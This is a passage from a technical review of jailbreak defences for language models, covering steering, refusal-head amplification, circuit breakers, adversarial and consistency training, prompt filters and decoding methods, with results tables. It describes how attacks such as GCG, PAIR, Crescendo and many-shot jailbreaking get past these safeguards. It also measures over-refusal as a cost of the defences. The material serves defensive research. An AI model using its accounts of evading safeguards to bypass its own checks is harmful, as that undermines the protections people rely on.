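where the bars are averages over those words. A statistical test keeps the features that shift consistently in one direction. CC-Delta ranks them by the size of the typical shift relative to its spread, then adds the average shift back to the top features while the model runs.

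The decoder is linear apart from a constant, so CC-Delta's whole edit still amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activation on every prompt. Its selectivity comes from choosing a better direction for that vector.

Assogba and colleagues built the edit from 2,020 pairs covering five jailbreaks that wrap a request in a template. They tested it on four models with those five jailbreaks and seven others. They scored safety as 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, not as an attack success rate. When no utility measure was allowed to fall by more than 10 points, the edit raised average safety from 57.7 to 69.6. Ordinary difference-of-means steering reached 63.8 under the same limit. Adding a reminder to the prompt to behave responsibly reached 66.3 with almost no loss of utility.

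The next table shows safety against PAIR. The limits are the largest loss allowed on any one utility measure.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, 10-point limit | Ordinary steering, 10-point limit | CC-Delta, 25-point limit | Ordinary steering, 25-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 67.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 18.3 |
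| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 21.1 | 62.9 | 27.5 |

CC-Delta consistently beats ordinary steering, but it improves safety only slightly if the developer can accept little loss of utility. With no limit on that loss, CC-Delta scored about 99 for safety in the main test, mainly because the models no longer wrote usable text. Fluency fell to 20 per cent or less on all four models and to zero on two.

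Most of the damage was to instruction-following, which declined roughly in step with the rise in safety. This fits Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. If jailbreaks work by exploiting a model's training to follow instructions, making them less effective may also make the model worse at following instructions.

In Llama 3.1, all of the top 25 features were weaker inside the jailbreaks, and only six were active there. CC-Delta thus mostly restores signals that the jailbreak has suppressed. The meaning of those signals is unclear, since automatic descriptions link the top feature to legal limits on speech but others to musicians and health drinks.

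### Turning up the parts that detect and refuse

Chu and colleagues strengthen the components that produce the refusal signal by multiplying their weights. They look for three kinds of component using 51 pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that make one prompt harmful, such as "bomb" in place of "model".

Detection heads are attention heads that respond to the harmful word. The score for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is the extra attention that the prompt's last token pays to the words that differ:

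$$D_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(A_{\ell,h}^{\text{harm}}[\text{last}, t] - A_{\ell,h}^{\text{neutral}}[\text{last}, t]\big)\right]$$

$A$ is the head's attention and $T$ is the set of positions where the two prompts differ.

Refusal heads are attention heads that push the residual stream towards refusal while the model writes its answer. Chu and colleagues compute a refusal direction $d_\ell$ for each layer from the answers to the paired prompts, then measure how much of each head's average output $o_{\ell,h}$ lies along it:

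$$c_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle o_{\ell,h},\, d_\ell \rangle\big]$$

The same formula scores safety neurons in the MLPs by what they add to the residual stream.

The edit doubles the output weights of the top 3 per cent of detection heads and the top 3 per cent of refusal heads. In Llama 3 8B, 3 per cent is about 30 heads. For most of the models, the edit also multiplies the output weights of the top 1 per cent of safety neurons by 1.5.

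Multiplying these components' contribution to the refusal score increases it in proportion to its size, whereas adding a fixed amount raises every prompt's score equally. In the worked example, if these components supplied the whole score, doubling their contribution would raise the jailbreak from 1.0 to 2.0, enough for a refusal, and the harmless prompt only from 0.2 to 0.4. A jailbreak with a score of 0.1 would reach only 0.2, too low for a refusal.

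Across six models, the average share of safe answers under GCG rose from 43.2 to 69.7 per cent in a test that ran the attack from scratch against the edited models. The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 1.7 per cent on four standard benchmarks, though its detailed results average to a loss of about 2.0 points. The losses were uneven, with Qwen2.5 7B falling from 79.2 to 71.6 per cent on a test of physical common sense.

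A separate test compared the components. The table shows the average share of safe answers under GCG and under ADV-LLM, an attack that trains a language model to write jailbreaks.

| Components strengthened | GCG | ADV-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 9.0% |
| Detection heads | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| Refusal heads | 64.0% | 28.7% |
| Safety neurons | 72.2% | 34.3% |
| Detection and refusal heads | 75.2% | 50.2% |
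| All three | 85.5% | 56.2% |

Strengthening detection and refusal together worked better than strengthening either alone, but strengthening more components, or strengthening them further, sometimes made models less safe. On Llama 3, also strengthening the safety neurons cut the share of safe answers under ADV-LLM from 89 to 27 per cent. Multiplying both kinds of head by four instead of two left every model with at most 8 per cent safe answers under GCG. Some of those answers may have been broken text that the judge misclassified, but the models were no longer refusing reliably.

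Over-refusal also rose, from an average of 34.1 to 41.3 per cent on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky. It rose by nearly 17 points on Mistral and fell by about 5 on Llama 2. Chu and colleagues call these changes marginal, which is hard to accept for Mistral.

One test checked whether the chosen components matter. Setting increasing numbers of detection heads or safety neurons to zero sharply reduced how much the refusal heads pushed towards refusal. Removing equal numbers of random heads or neurons hardly changed the push, averaged over ten random draws.

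This is good evidence that the model uses the chosen components to refuse. It doesn't show that they are the best ones to strengthen, because the random comparison removed components but didn't scale any up. The Llama 3 results are another reason for caution, because the edit worked even though the proposed route from detection to refusal was barely visible. When Chu and colleagues replaced the detection heads' output on harmful prompts with their output on neutral ones, the refusal heads' signal moved only 0.7 per cent of the way to its neutral level, compared with 19.5 to 34.6 per cent in the other five models. Yet doubling those heads raised Llama 3's safe answers under GCG from 72 to 97 per cent.

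### Recognition and refusal as separate signals

Chua and colleagues found that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026) describes an experiment that found a harmfulness direction at the instruction's tokens and a refusal direction at the tokens just after it.

Detecting a topic evidently doesn't determine how a model responds to it. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives an example from political censorship. Simple classifiers could detect politically sensitive prompts from the activations of four models with at least 93.8 per cent accuracy, but one of the models produced propaganda in 94 per cent of its answers, while another answered accurately in 88 per cent.

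Frank then looked for the components that connect detection to refusal. In Qwen3 8B, one attention head in layer 17 seems to act as a trigger. It supplies less than 1 per cent of the refusal signal at the output and ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads by that measure, but switching it off weakened five of the six later heads tested. Chu and colleagues choose refusal heads by a similar measure of direct contribution, so they could miss a trigger like this one. But finding the trigger may not be enough to control refusals. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 test prompts with its trigger head switched off, and 18 of 30 after an intervention on 26 heads.

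The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals limits what a defender can gain by amplifying refusal alone. If a jailbreak leaves the harmfulness signal intact, a defender can use it to decide when to strengthen refusal, as AdaSteer does. But if the jailbreak hides the harm, there is little signal to amplify, and a fixed increase in refusal large enough to stop the attack will also make the model refuse harmless prompts. In tests by Weng and colleagues, ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites requests and hides them inside other tasks, left the weakest harmfulness signal and succeeded most often. Harmless prompts that models wrongly refused had raised harmfulness signals and usually stronger refusal signals too, so strengthening either signal is likely to make over-refusal worse.

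Weng and colleagues also built a system, Sentinel, that reads the model's harmfulness and refusal signals before the model starts to answer. A classifier uses them to decide whether to add a safety reminder to the prompt, a reminder to be helpful, both or neither. They tested it on eight models, using jailbreaks that had previously worked, harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the models had refused, and ordinary requests. The average error rate over the three groups was 38.1 per cent with the harmfulness signal alone, 35.0 per cent with the refusal signal alone and 30.3 per cent with both. With both signals, 35.2 per cent of the jailbreaks still succeeded. Adding the safety reminder to every prompt blocked slightly more jailbreaks than Sentinel, but the models refused 85.2 per cent of the risky-sounding harmless prompts, compared with 55.7 per cent under Sentinel.

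## What do circuit breakers do to a model's internal representations?

Chua and colleagues found that even when a jailbreak hides the harm in a request, the harmfulness signal usually returns while the model is writing its answer. Circuit breakers act at this stage by disrupting the internal states that produce harmful text, so that the model can't continue writing it.

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They argue that many prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but that the internal states a model uses to write it are "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If so, a defender needs examples of harmful answers but not of attacks. Zou and colleagues therefore call the method attack-agnostic. They add that an attacker has to keep control of the model for the whole answer, so every token gives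 the defence another chance to work.

### Representation Rerouting

The main version of the circuit breaker method, Representation Rerouting, uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama 3, it also contains refusals, so that the model keeps its ability to refuse.

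The first dataset is harder to use with an aligned model, because a harmful request tends to put the model into a refusing state. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some examples, leaving only the harmful answers. On Llama 3 8B, this lowered the average attack success rate over six tests from 5.8 to 2.5 per cent.

The training compares the original model, whose weights stay fixed, with a copy that changes. Let $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{cb}}$ be their activations on the same piece of harmful text. The rerouting loss is

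$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{h_{\text{orig}} \cdot h_{\text{cb}}}{\|h_{\text{orig}}\|\,\|h_{\text{cb}}\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose the original vector is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. If the copy still produces $(3, 4)$, the loss is $(9 + 16)/25 = 1$. If training has moved the vector to $(5, 0)$, the loss is $15/25 = 0.6$, and at $(4, -3)$ it is $(12 - 12)/25 = 0$. At $(-3, -4)$ the cosine is −1, but ReLU keeps the loss at 0, so turning the vector past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. Doubling the vector to $(6, 8)$ leaves the loss at 1, because the loss depends only on direction.

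The loss doesn't specify where the vector should end up. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a huge range of directions is at right angles to the original, and the later layers probably can't use most of them. The edited model therefore often starts a harmful answer and then produces meaningless text, whereas a model edited with DELMAN would give a stock refusal. Zou and colleagues suggest aiming for a refusal direction instead, but leave this to future work.

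On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two vectors:

$$L_r = \|h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{cb}}\|_2$$

Moving $(3, 4)$ to $(4, -3)$ would cost $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ here, so the change that removes the loss on harmful text is expensive on harmless text. The full loss combines the two with weights that change during training:

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

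where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number. For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150. The weights are about 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Training thus concentrates first on disrupting harmful states and gradually pays more attention to preserving the rest.

Zou and colleagues trained a low-rank (LoRA) adapter in layers 0 to 20, applying the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. When they gave the edited Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer, from layer 10 onwards its activations diverged from the original model's, even before it generated any text.

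### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the method with HarmBench requests. The table gives the ASR for some of their tests, the average over all ten, and the MT-Bench score. RR stands for Representation Rerouting. R2D2 is a version of Mistral 7B trained to resist GCG by the HarmBench team, which included Zou.

| Test | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with RR | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with RR |
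|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
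| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The averages fell sharply, and MT-Bench scores hardly changed. Some of Mistral's improvement again amounted to basic safety training, since the original model answered more than half of the harmful requests without any jailbreak. Zou and colleagues had also used ready-made attacks from HarmBench's validation set to choose their training settings, so the attacks were not entirely new to them.

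R2D2 comes from adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to resist the prompts the attack finds. It beat Representation Rerouting on GCG, the attack it had trained against, and on translated requests, but it was little better than the ordinary Mistral model against PAIR. This is good evidence that training on harmful answers can protect more broadly than training against one attack. The comparison is imperfect, though, because R2D2 had received only supervised fine-tuning, which may partly explain its low MT-Bench score.

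Circuit breakers slightly increased over-refusal. On 500 harmless requests from real conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent for Llama 3. R2D2 refused 10.6 per cent.

The method also reduced harmful behaviour in a model that reads images and in one that uses software tools. With optimised images, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 91.0 to 14.3 per cent. When the tester forced Llama 3 to begin its reply with a tool call, harmful calls fell from 82 to 14 per cent.

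Protection depended on the kinds of harm in the training data. Zou and colleagues divided the circuit breaker set into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted requests in its own category well, but training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against the other categories than training on a broad one such as illegal activities. Defenders therefore need examples that cover the harms they want to prevent, even if they don't need examples of attacks.

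### Reading the activations without changing them

Zou and colleagues tried a simpler design with the same data. They trained a classifier, called a harmfulness probe, to distinguish activations on harmful answers from activations on the retain set. The probe checks the activations at every token of the answer. If it flags any token, the system stops the model and shows a refusal.

With its threshold set to roughly match Representation Rerouting's over-refusal, a probe built from a small neural network cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over five tests from 80.6 to 14.3 per cent on Mistral, compared with 11.2 per cent for rerouting. On Llama 3, the probe cut the ASR from 32.6 to 6.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for rerouting. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from monitoring the whole answer, which a defender can do without retraining the model. However, the attacks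 were not designed to fool the probe. The probe is also easier to remove than rerouting, because anyone running an open model can leave it out.

### Does the protection hold against other attacks?

The embedding-space attack in the table directly adjusts the vectors that the model receives in place of words, so its input need not correspond to any text. Zou and colleagues included it to represent a very powerful attacker. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found the low ASRs suspicious because attacks with so few constraints had almost always succeeded in other areas of machine learning.

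They made a few simple changes to the attack and ran it on the same two edited models. The attack success rate rose from 15.7 to 100 per cent on Mistral and from 9.6 to 100 per cent on Llama 3. A better search accounted for about half of the rise, taking the rates to 57.2 and 51.7 per cent. The rest came from judging several answers per request.

Schwinn and Geisler note that their attack also succeeded every time on Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model, so the weakness isn't specific to circuit breakers. They also call access to embeddings unrealistic for closed models, whose users can send only text. The result therefore overturns the original claim about embedding-space attacks, but provides little evidence about how well circuit breakers resist written jailbreaks.

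*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later test that did use text. A stronger version of GCG succeeded on 23 per cent of 200 HarmBench requests against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, compared with 2 per cent for ordinary GCG. The stronger version succeeded on 73 per cent against Llama 3 without circuit breakers, so the edit still prevented many successes. Nasr and colleagues later got past 12 defences, including circuit breakers.

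Longer conversations pose the most serious challenge to the idea behind circuit breakers. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards a harmful one. They ran an automated version 20 times for each of ten harmful goals, and 54.2 per cent of the attacks on the circuit-breaker Llama 3 succeeded, only slightly below the rate for the original Llama 3. The exact rate is uncertain because a language model judged which attacks succeeded, and its judgements didn't always match the researchers'.

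Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the model's activations on the final harmful answer. They used a classifier that told harmful from harmless single-turn answers with 99.9 per cent accuracy. As they gave the model more of the preceding conversation, the classifier generally labelled fewer tokens of the answer as harmful. With the full conversation, the activations mostly resembled those on harmless text. When they replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the activations on the same answer moved towards the harmful group.

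A model's internal state while it writes harmful text can therefore depend on how the attacker elicited that text, contrary to the central premise of circuit breakers. Pasting the conversation into one long prompt had nearly the same effect on the activations as spreading it over separate turns.

The claim that circuit breakers are attack-agnostic is partly true. They protect against many single-turn attacks that were not used in their training, which is the setting Zou and colleagues said they were addressing. But they work only when the model's internal states during harmful output resemble the harmful states from training. An attacker who can make the model treat a harmful answer as harmless avoids the circuit breaker, just as an attacker who disguises a request avoids a refusal.

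### Latent adversarial training

One way to cover more internal states is to look for dangerous ones during training. Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. Latent adversarial training searches in the model's activations instead, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. Assogba and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for CC-Delta, give the objective as

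$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon}\; \Big[\, L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y_{\text{safe}}\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y_{\text{harm}}\big) \Big]$$

$f_\theta$ is the part of the model before the disturbance $\delta$, and $g_\theta$ is the part after it. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives an answer low probability. The inner search finds the disturbance that most favours the harmful answer over the safe one, and training then changes the weights so that the model favours the safe answer despite the disturbance. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the disturbance small enough to leave the prompt's meaning mostly intact.

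Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, measured how Llama 2 7B's activations differ between harmful and harmless instructions. After latent adversarial training, two directions accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in these differences, compared with 54 per cent in the original model. The training had concentrated the refusal signal, although they had expected it to spread the signal out.

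A concentrated refusal signal may be easier to remove. When Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, the model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9 per cent of 520 harmful requests, the original model refused 20.4 per cent, and a model trained against disturbances to its input vectors refused 38.1 per cent. The gap between the first two rates is small enough to be chance, but removing the direction taken from the latent-trained model reduced refusals the most in all three models.

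Abbas and colleagues didn't test written jailbreaks, so their results concern only attackers who can change activations. Over-refusal is another known problem with this kind of training, and *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) adds a calibration step to reduce it.

### Activation Consistency Training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from the fact that an aligned model usually refuses a harmful request when someone asks plainly. The model's activations on the plain request can then serve as a target for its activations on a jailbreak of that request. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) minimises the distance between them:

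$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(p_{\text{jailbreak}})[\ell, t] - h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell, t]\big\|^2$$

The sum covers every layer $\ell$ and the final tokens $t$ that the two prompts share, and $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights. Circuit breakers push activations away from a harmful state without specifying where they should go, whereas ACT pulls them towards a state that already leads to a refusal. However, ACT needs examples of jailbreaks, so its design does not make it attack-agnostic.

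*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied the method to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models can identify a request as harmful and then generate reasoning that leads them to answer it anyway. Training on the model's outputs has to cover all this reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. ACT trains on about six formatting tokens, which sit between the user's request and the reasoning and are the same for every prompt.

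For each of five models, Shah and colleagues used about 100 plain HarmBench requests, each paired with a jailbreak made by PAIR or a similar method. They also trained the model to keep its activations unchanged on 100 harmless prompts. For comparison, they used the same pairs for output training, which trains the model to answer each jailbreak as it answers the plain request.

The researchers ran a static test and a regenerated one. For the regenerated test, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks against each defended model. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any of 40 attempts worked.

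| Model | Static ASR: original | ACT | Regenerated ASR: original | ACT | Output training | MMLU: original | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 100% | 14% | 36% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 88% | 33% | 57% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
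| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

These are strong results for a regenerated test with so many attempts. But the attacking model learned from PAIR-style examples, and ACT's training also used PAIR-style jailbreaks, so the test mostly shows that ACT works against new prompts of a familiar kind. Shah and colleagues did not try white-box attacks that use gradients. ACT was also much weaker against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or other data that the model reads. A similar attacking model still succeeded on 37 per cent of prompt-injection examples with GPT-OSS and 96 per cent with Gemma.

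Another experiment supports the idea that ACT models settle on a refusal before they start reasoning. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the original model that ended in a decision to answer. All five ACT models still refused at least 98 per cent of these jailbreaks, while most of the models with output training began to comply.

ACT lowered MMLU scores by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 1.7 for output training. Its effect on over-refusal in reasoning models is unclear, because Shah and colleagues measured false refusals only for a related steering method. They took the average shift that ACT caused in the activations and added a multiple of it to the original model's activations. In Qwen3 8B, a large multiple made the model refuse every jailbreak but also 21 per cent of harmless prompts. Half that multiple stopped only 61 per cent of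 jailbreaks, with no false refusals. In Qwen3 1.7B, a multiple that stopped 99 per cent of jailbreaks also made the model refuse 56 per cent of harmless prompts. Models trained with ACT may do better, since their shift can vary with the prompt. Subtracting the average shift from the ACT version of Qwen3 8B cut its refusals of jailbreaks to 1 per cent, so someone with both sets of weights can undo the defence.

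Irpan and colleagues measured over-refusal in models trained with ACT, though without reasoning. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT cut the average attack success rate over two collections of jailbreaks from 57.5 to 38.1 per cent, while output training cut it to 5.7 per cent. ACT also reduced the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered from 93.8 to 88.3 per cent, while output training reduced it to 75.5 per cent. On four Gemma models, ACT caused almost no extra refusals but again blocked fewer jailbreaks than output training.

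The two studies therefore differ on which method gives more protection. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, but the studies also used different jailbreaks, judges and training settings. Results from an overlapping team suggest that how training on outputs is done also matters. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own answers to jailbreaks during training. A frozen copy of the model, shown only the plain request, scored each token. The trained model blocked jailbreaks from a similar attacking model on about 99 per cent of new requests, without any training on activations.

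## What do safeguards placed around the model add?

Circuit breakers and consistency training require access to the model's weights. A developer who uses somebody else's model through a paid service doesn't have that access, but can still change the prompt before the model receives it and check the answer before the user sees it. The company that runs the model can also change how it picks each word. None of these safeguards alters the main weights, so adding, updating or removing them doesn't require retraining the model.

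### Changing or checking the prompt

The simplest safeguard is a safety reminder, a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to answer responsibly. Safe demonstrations are harmful requests followed by refusals, added to the prompt for the model to imitate. A perplexity filter rejects prompts that look like gibberish, and paraphrasing uses a language model to reword the prompt. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared these four defences with two others. Self-examination asks the model whether its own answer is harmful, and their own method changes how the model chooses its first two tokens. The table gives each attack's ASR on Vicuna 7B, judged by a list of refusal phrases, and the time per token relative to no defence.

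| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Safety reminder | 42% | 70% | 48% | 100% | 1.01 |
| Safe demonstrations | 70% | 80% | 54% | 100% | 1.01 |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 70% | 26% | 100% | 1.80 |
| SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.07 |
| Self-examination | 12% | 4% | 12% | 88% | 1.18 |

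Perplexity measures how surprising a text of $n$ tokens is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. GCG's suffixes score very high, so the filter caught all of them. The other three attacks use ordinary sentences, and the filter had no effect on them.

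Reminders and demonstrations add almost no overhead, but their effectiveness depends on how well the model already refuses harmful requests. Safe demonstrations stopped every attack on the better-aligned Llama 2 7B. They also lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 3.96, which suggests that the model had started refusing ordinary requests too.

The position of a safety demonstration in the prompt strongly affects how well it works. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of harmful questions and answers so that the model continues the pattern. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, counter it with SafeEnd, which adds one fixed demonstration, a harmful request and its refusal, after the user's prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B with HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 63.5 per cent of the time with no defence, 58.0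 per cent with the demonstration at the start of the prompt, 42.5 per cent with it in the middle and 4.2 per cent with it at the end.

Chen and colleagues ran four attacks, including Crescendo, on requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. SafeEnd cut the average attack success rate from 76.7 to about 2 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2 to 1.9 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B. It also worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outsiders can use only through a paid service. False refusals on two sets of harmless prompts rose by at most 1.6 points, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a long query.

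It is unclear how many harmful examples the attacks used. Chen and colleagues state that the main tests used 32, but the attack success rates for many-shot jailbreaking without the defence match those they report elsewhere for 64 examples on Llama and 256 on Qwen. None of the four attacks targets the added demonstration.

The proposed explanation is that the harmful examples act as a kind of temporary fine-tuning that shifts the model's activations on the final request, and that the safe demonstration shifts them back. But a language model processes text from left to right, so a demonstration placed after the request can't change the activations already computed for it and can only influence the answer that follows. The model may instead be continuing the most recent pattern, which is now a refusal.

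### SmoothLLM's vote

GCG's suffixes usually stop working when a few of their characters change. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, use this weakness as a defence. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes a small share of the characters in each at random, and has the model answer them all. A judge labels each answer harmful or safe, and the system returns one of the answers from the majority. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a changed copy no longer works as a jailbreak. With ties counted as safe, the chance of returning a safe answer is

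$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, a single copy gives a safe answer 80 per cent of the time, and a vote among ten copies does so 99.4 per cent of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, a vote among ten copies gives a safe answer only 37 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single copy, and a vote among twenty does so only 24 per cent of the time. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only against jailbreaks that small changes usually break.

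SmoothLLM cut GCG's ASR on Vicuna from 98 to below 1 per cent, but only halved the ASR of PAIR, whose prompts still make sense with a few wrong letters. It also multiplies the number of queries by $N$, the number of altered copies it makes of each prompt, and the changes make ordinary prompts harder to read. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent.

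Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids this loss and still protects the model. The variant answers the original prompt unless every changed copy produces a harmful answer. As described, this rule should fail against GCG, because most changed copies produce safe answers and the system would answer the intact jailbreak. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but replaces the random characters with changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

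### Changing how the model chooses its first words

Xu and colleagues noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, the first words of a refusal are often still among the model's most likely tokens. SafeDecoding makes them more likely still. It needs a second copy of the model, called the expert, which Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on the original model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each step, SafeDecoding takes at least five tokens that both models rank highly and gives each token $x$ the value

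$$P(x) = p(x) + a\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(x) - p(x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability and $a$ is 3. It then rescales the values to add up to 1.

Suppose that, under a jailbreak, the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.20, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.40. With $a = 3$, the new values are $0.60 + 3(0.45 - 0.60) = 0.15$ for "Sure" and $0.20 + 3(0.40 - 0.20) = 0.80$ for "Sorry". A refusal is now the most likely opening, although the expert gave "Sure" a slightly higher probability. With $a = 1$, the method would copy the expert's probabilities. A larger $a$ amplifies the difference between the two models, so a modest amount of extra safety training has a large effect.

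SafeDecoding does this for only the first two tokens, which keeps it fast. MT-Bench scores fell slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2. But the method strengthens the same early tokens that ordinary safety training relies on, and it does nothing about the rest of the answer. Xu and colleagues found that the model first refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses. They call these cases rare, though 31 is 12 per cent of the total, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases would count them as safe. On Vicuna, GPT-4 gave the answers an average harmfulness score of at most 1.44 out of 5 for each attack, so such reversals can't have been common there.

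### Asking a model to judge the exchange

Self-examination did well on Vicuna except against DeepInception. But it reduced Llama 2's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 1.31, apparently because the model classified many of its own harmless answers as harmful.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, also use the model as its own judge, but have it grade the prompt before answering. The model grades the prompt for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and SelfGrader averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. It does the same with a grade for harmlessness and combines the two:

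$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_{\text{harm}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - s_{\text{safe}})$$

SelfGrader blocks any prompt that scores above 50. A prompt with a harmfulness grade of 80 and a harmlessness grade of 30 scores 75, so SelfGrader blocks it. Graded examples show the model what the scale means. Without them, SelfGrader let through 70.3 per cent of jailbreaks instead of 2.5 per cent. When it used only the harmfulness grade, it blocked 29.3 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 1.9 per cent when it used both grades.

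Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks on Llama 3 8B, and the SelfGrader guard cut the average attack success rate from 10.0 to 0.1 per cent. Since the undefended model already resisted nine jailbreaks in ten, the share of attacks that a guard lets through is more informative. When they checked only the prompt, as SelfGrader does, Llama Guard let through 70 per cent and WildGuard 39 per cent. SelfGrader was weakest on requests translated into other languages, letting through 11.7 per cent. Its check took 0.77 seconds, almost as long as the 0.86 seconds the model took to answer.

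### Constitutional Classifiers

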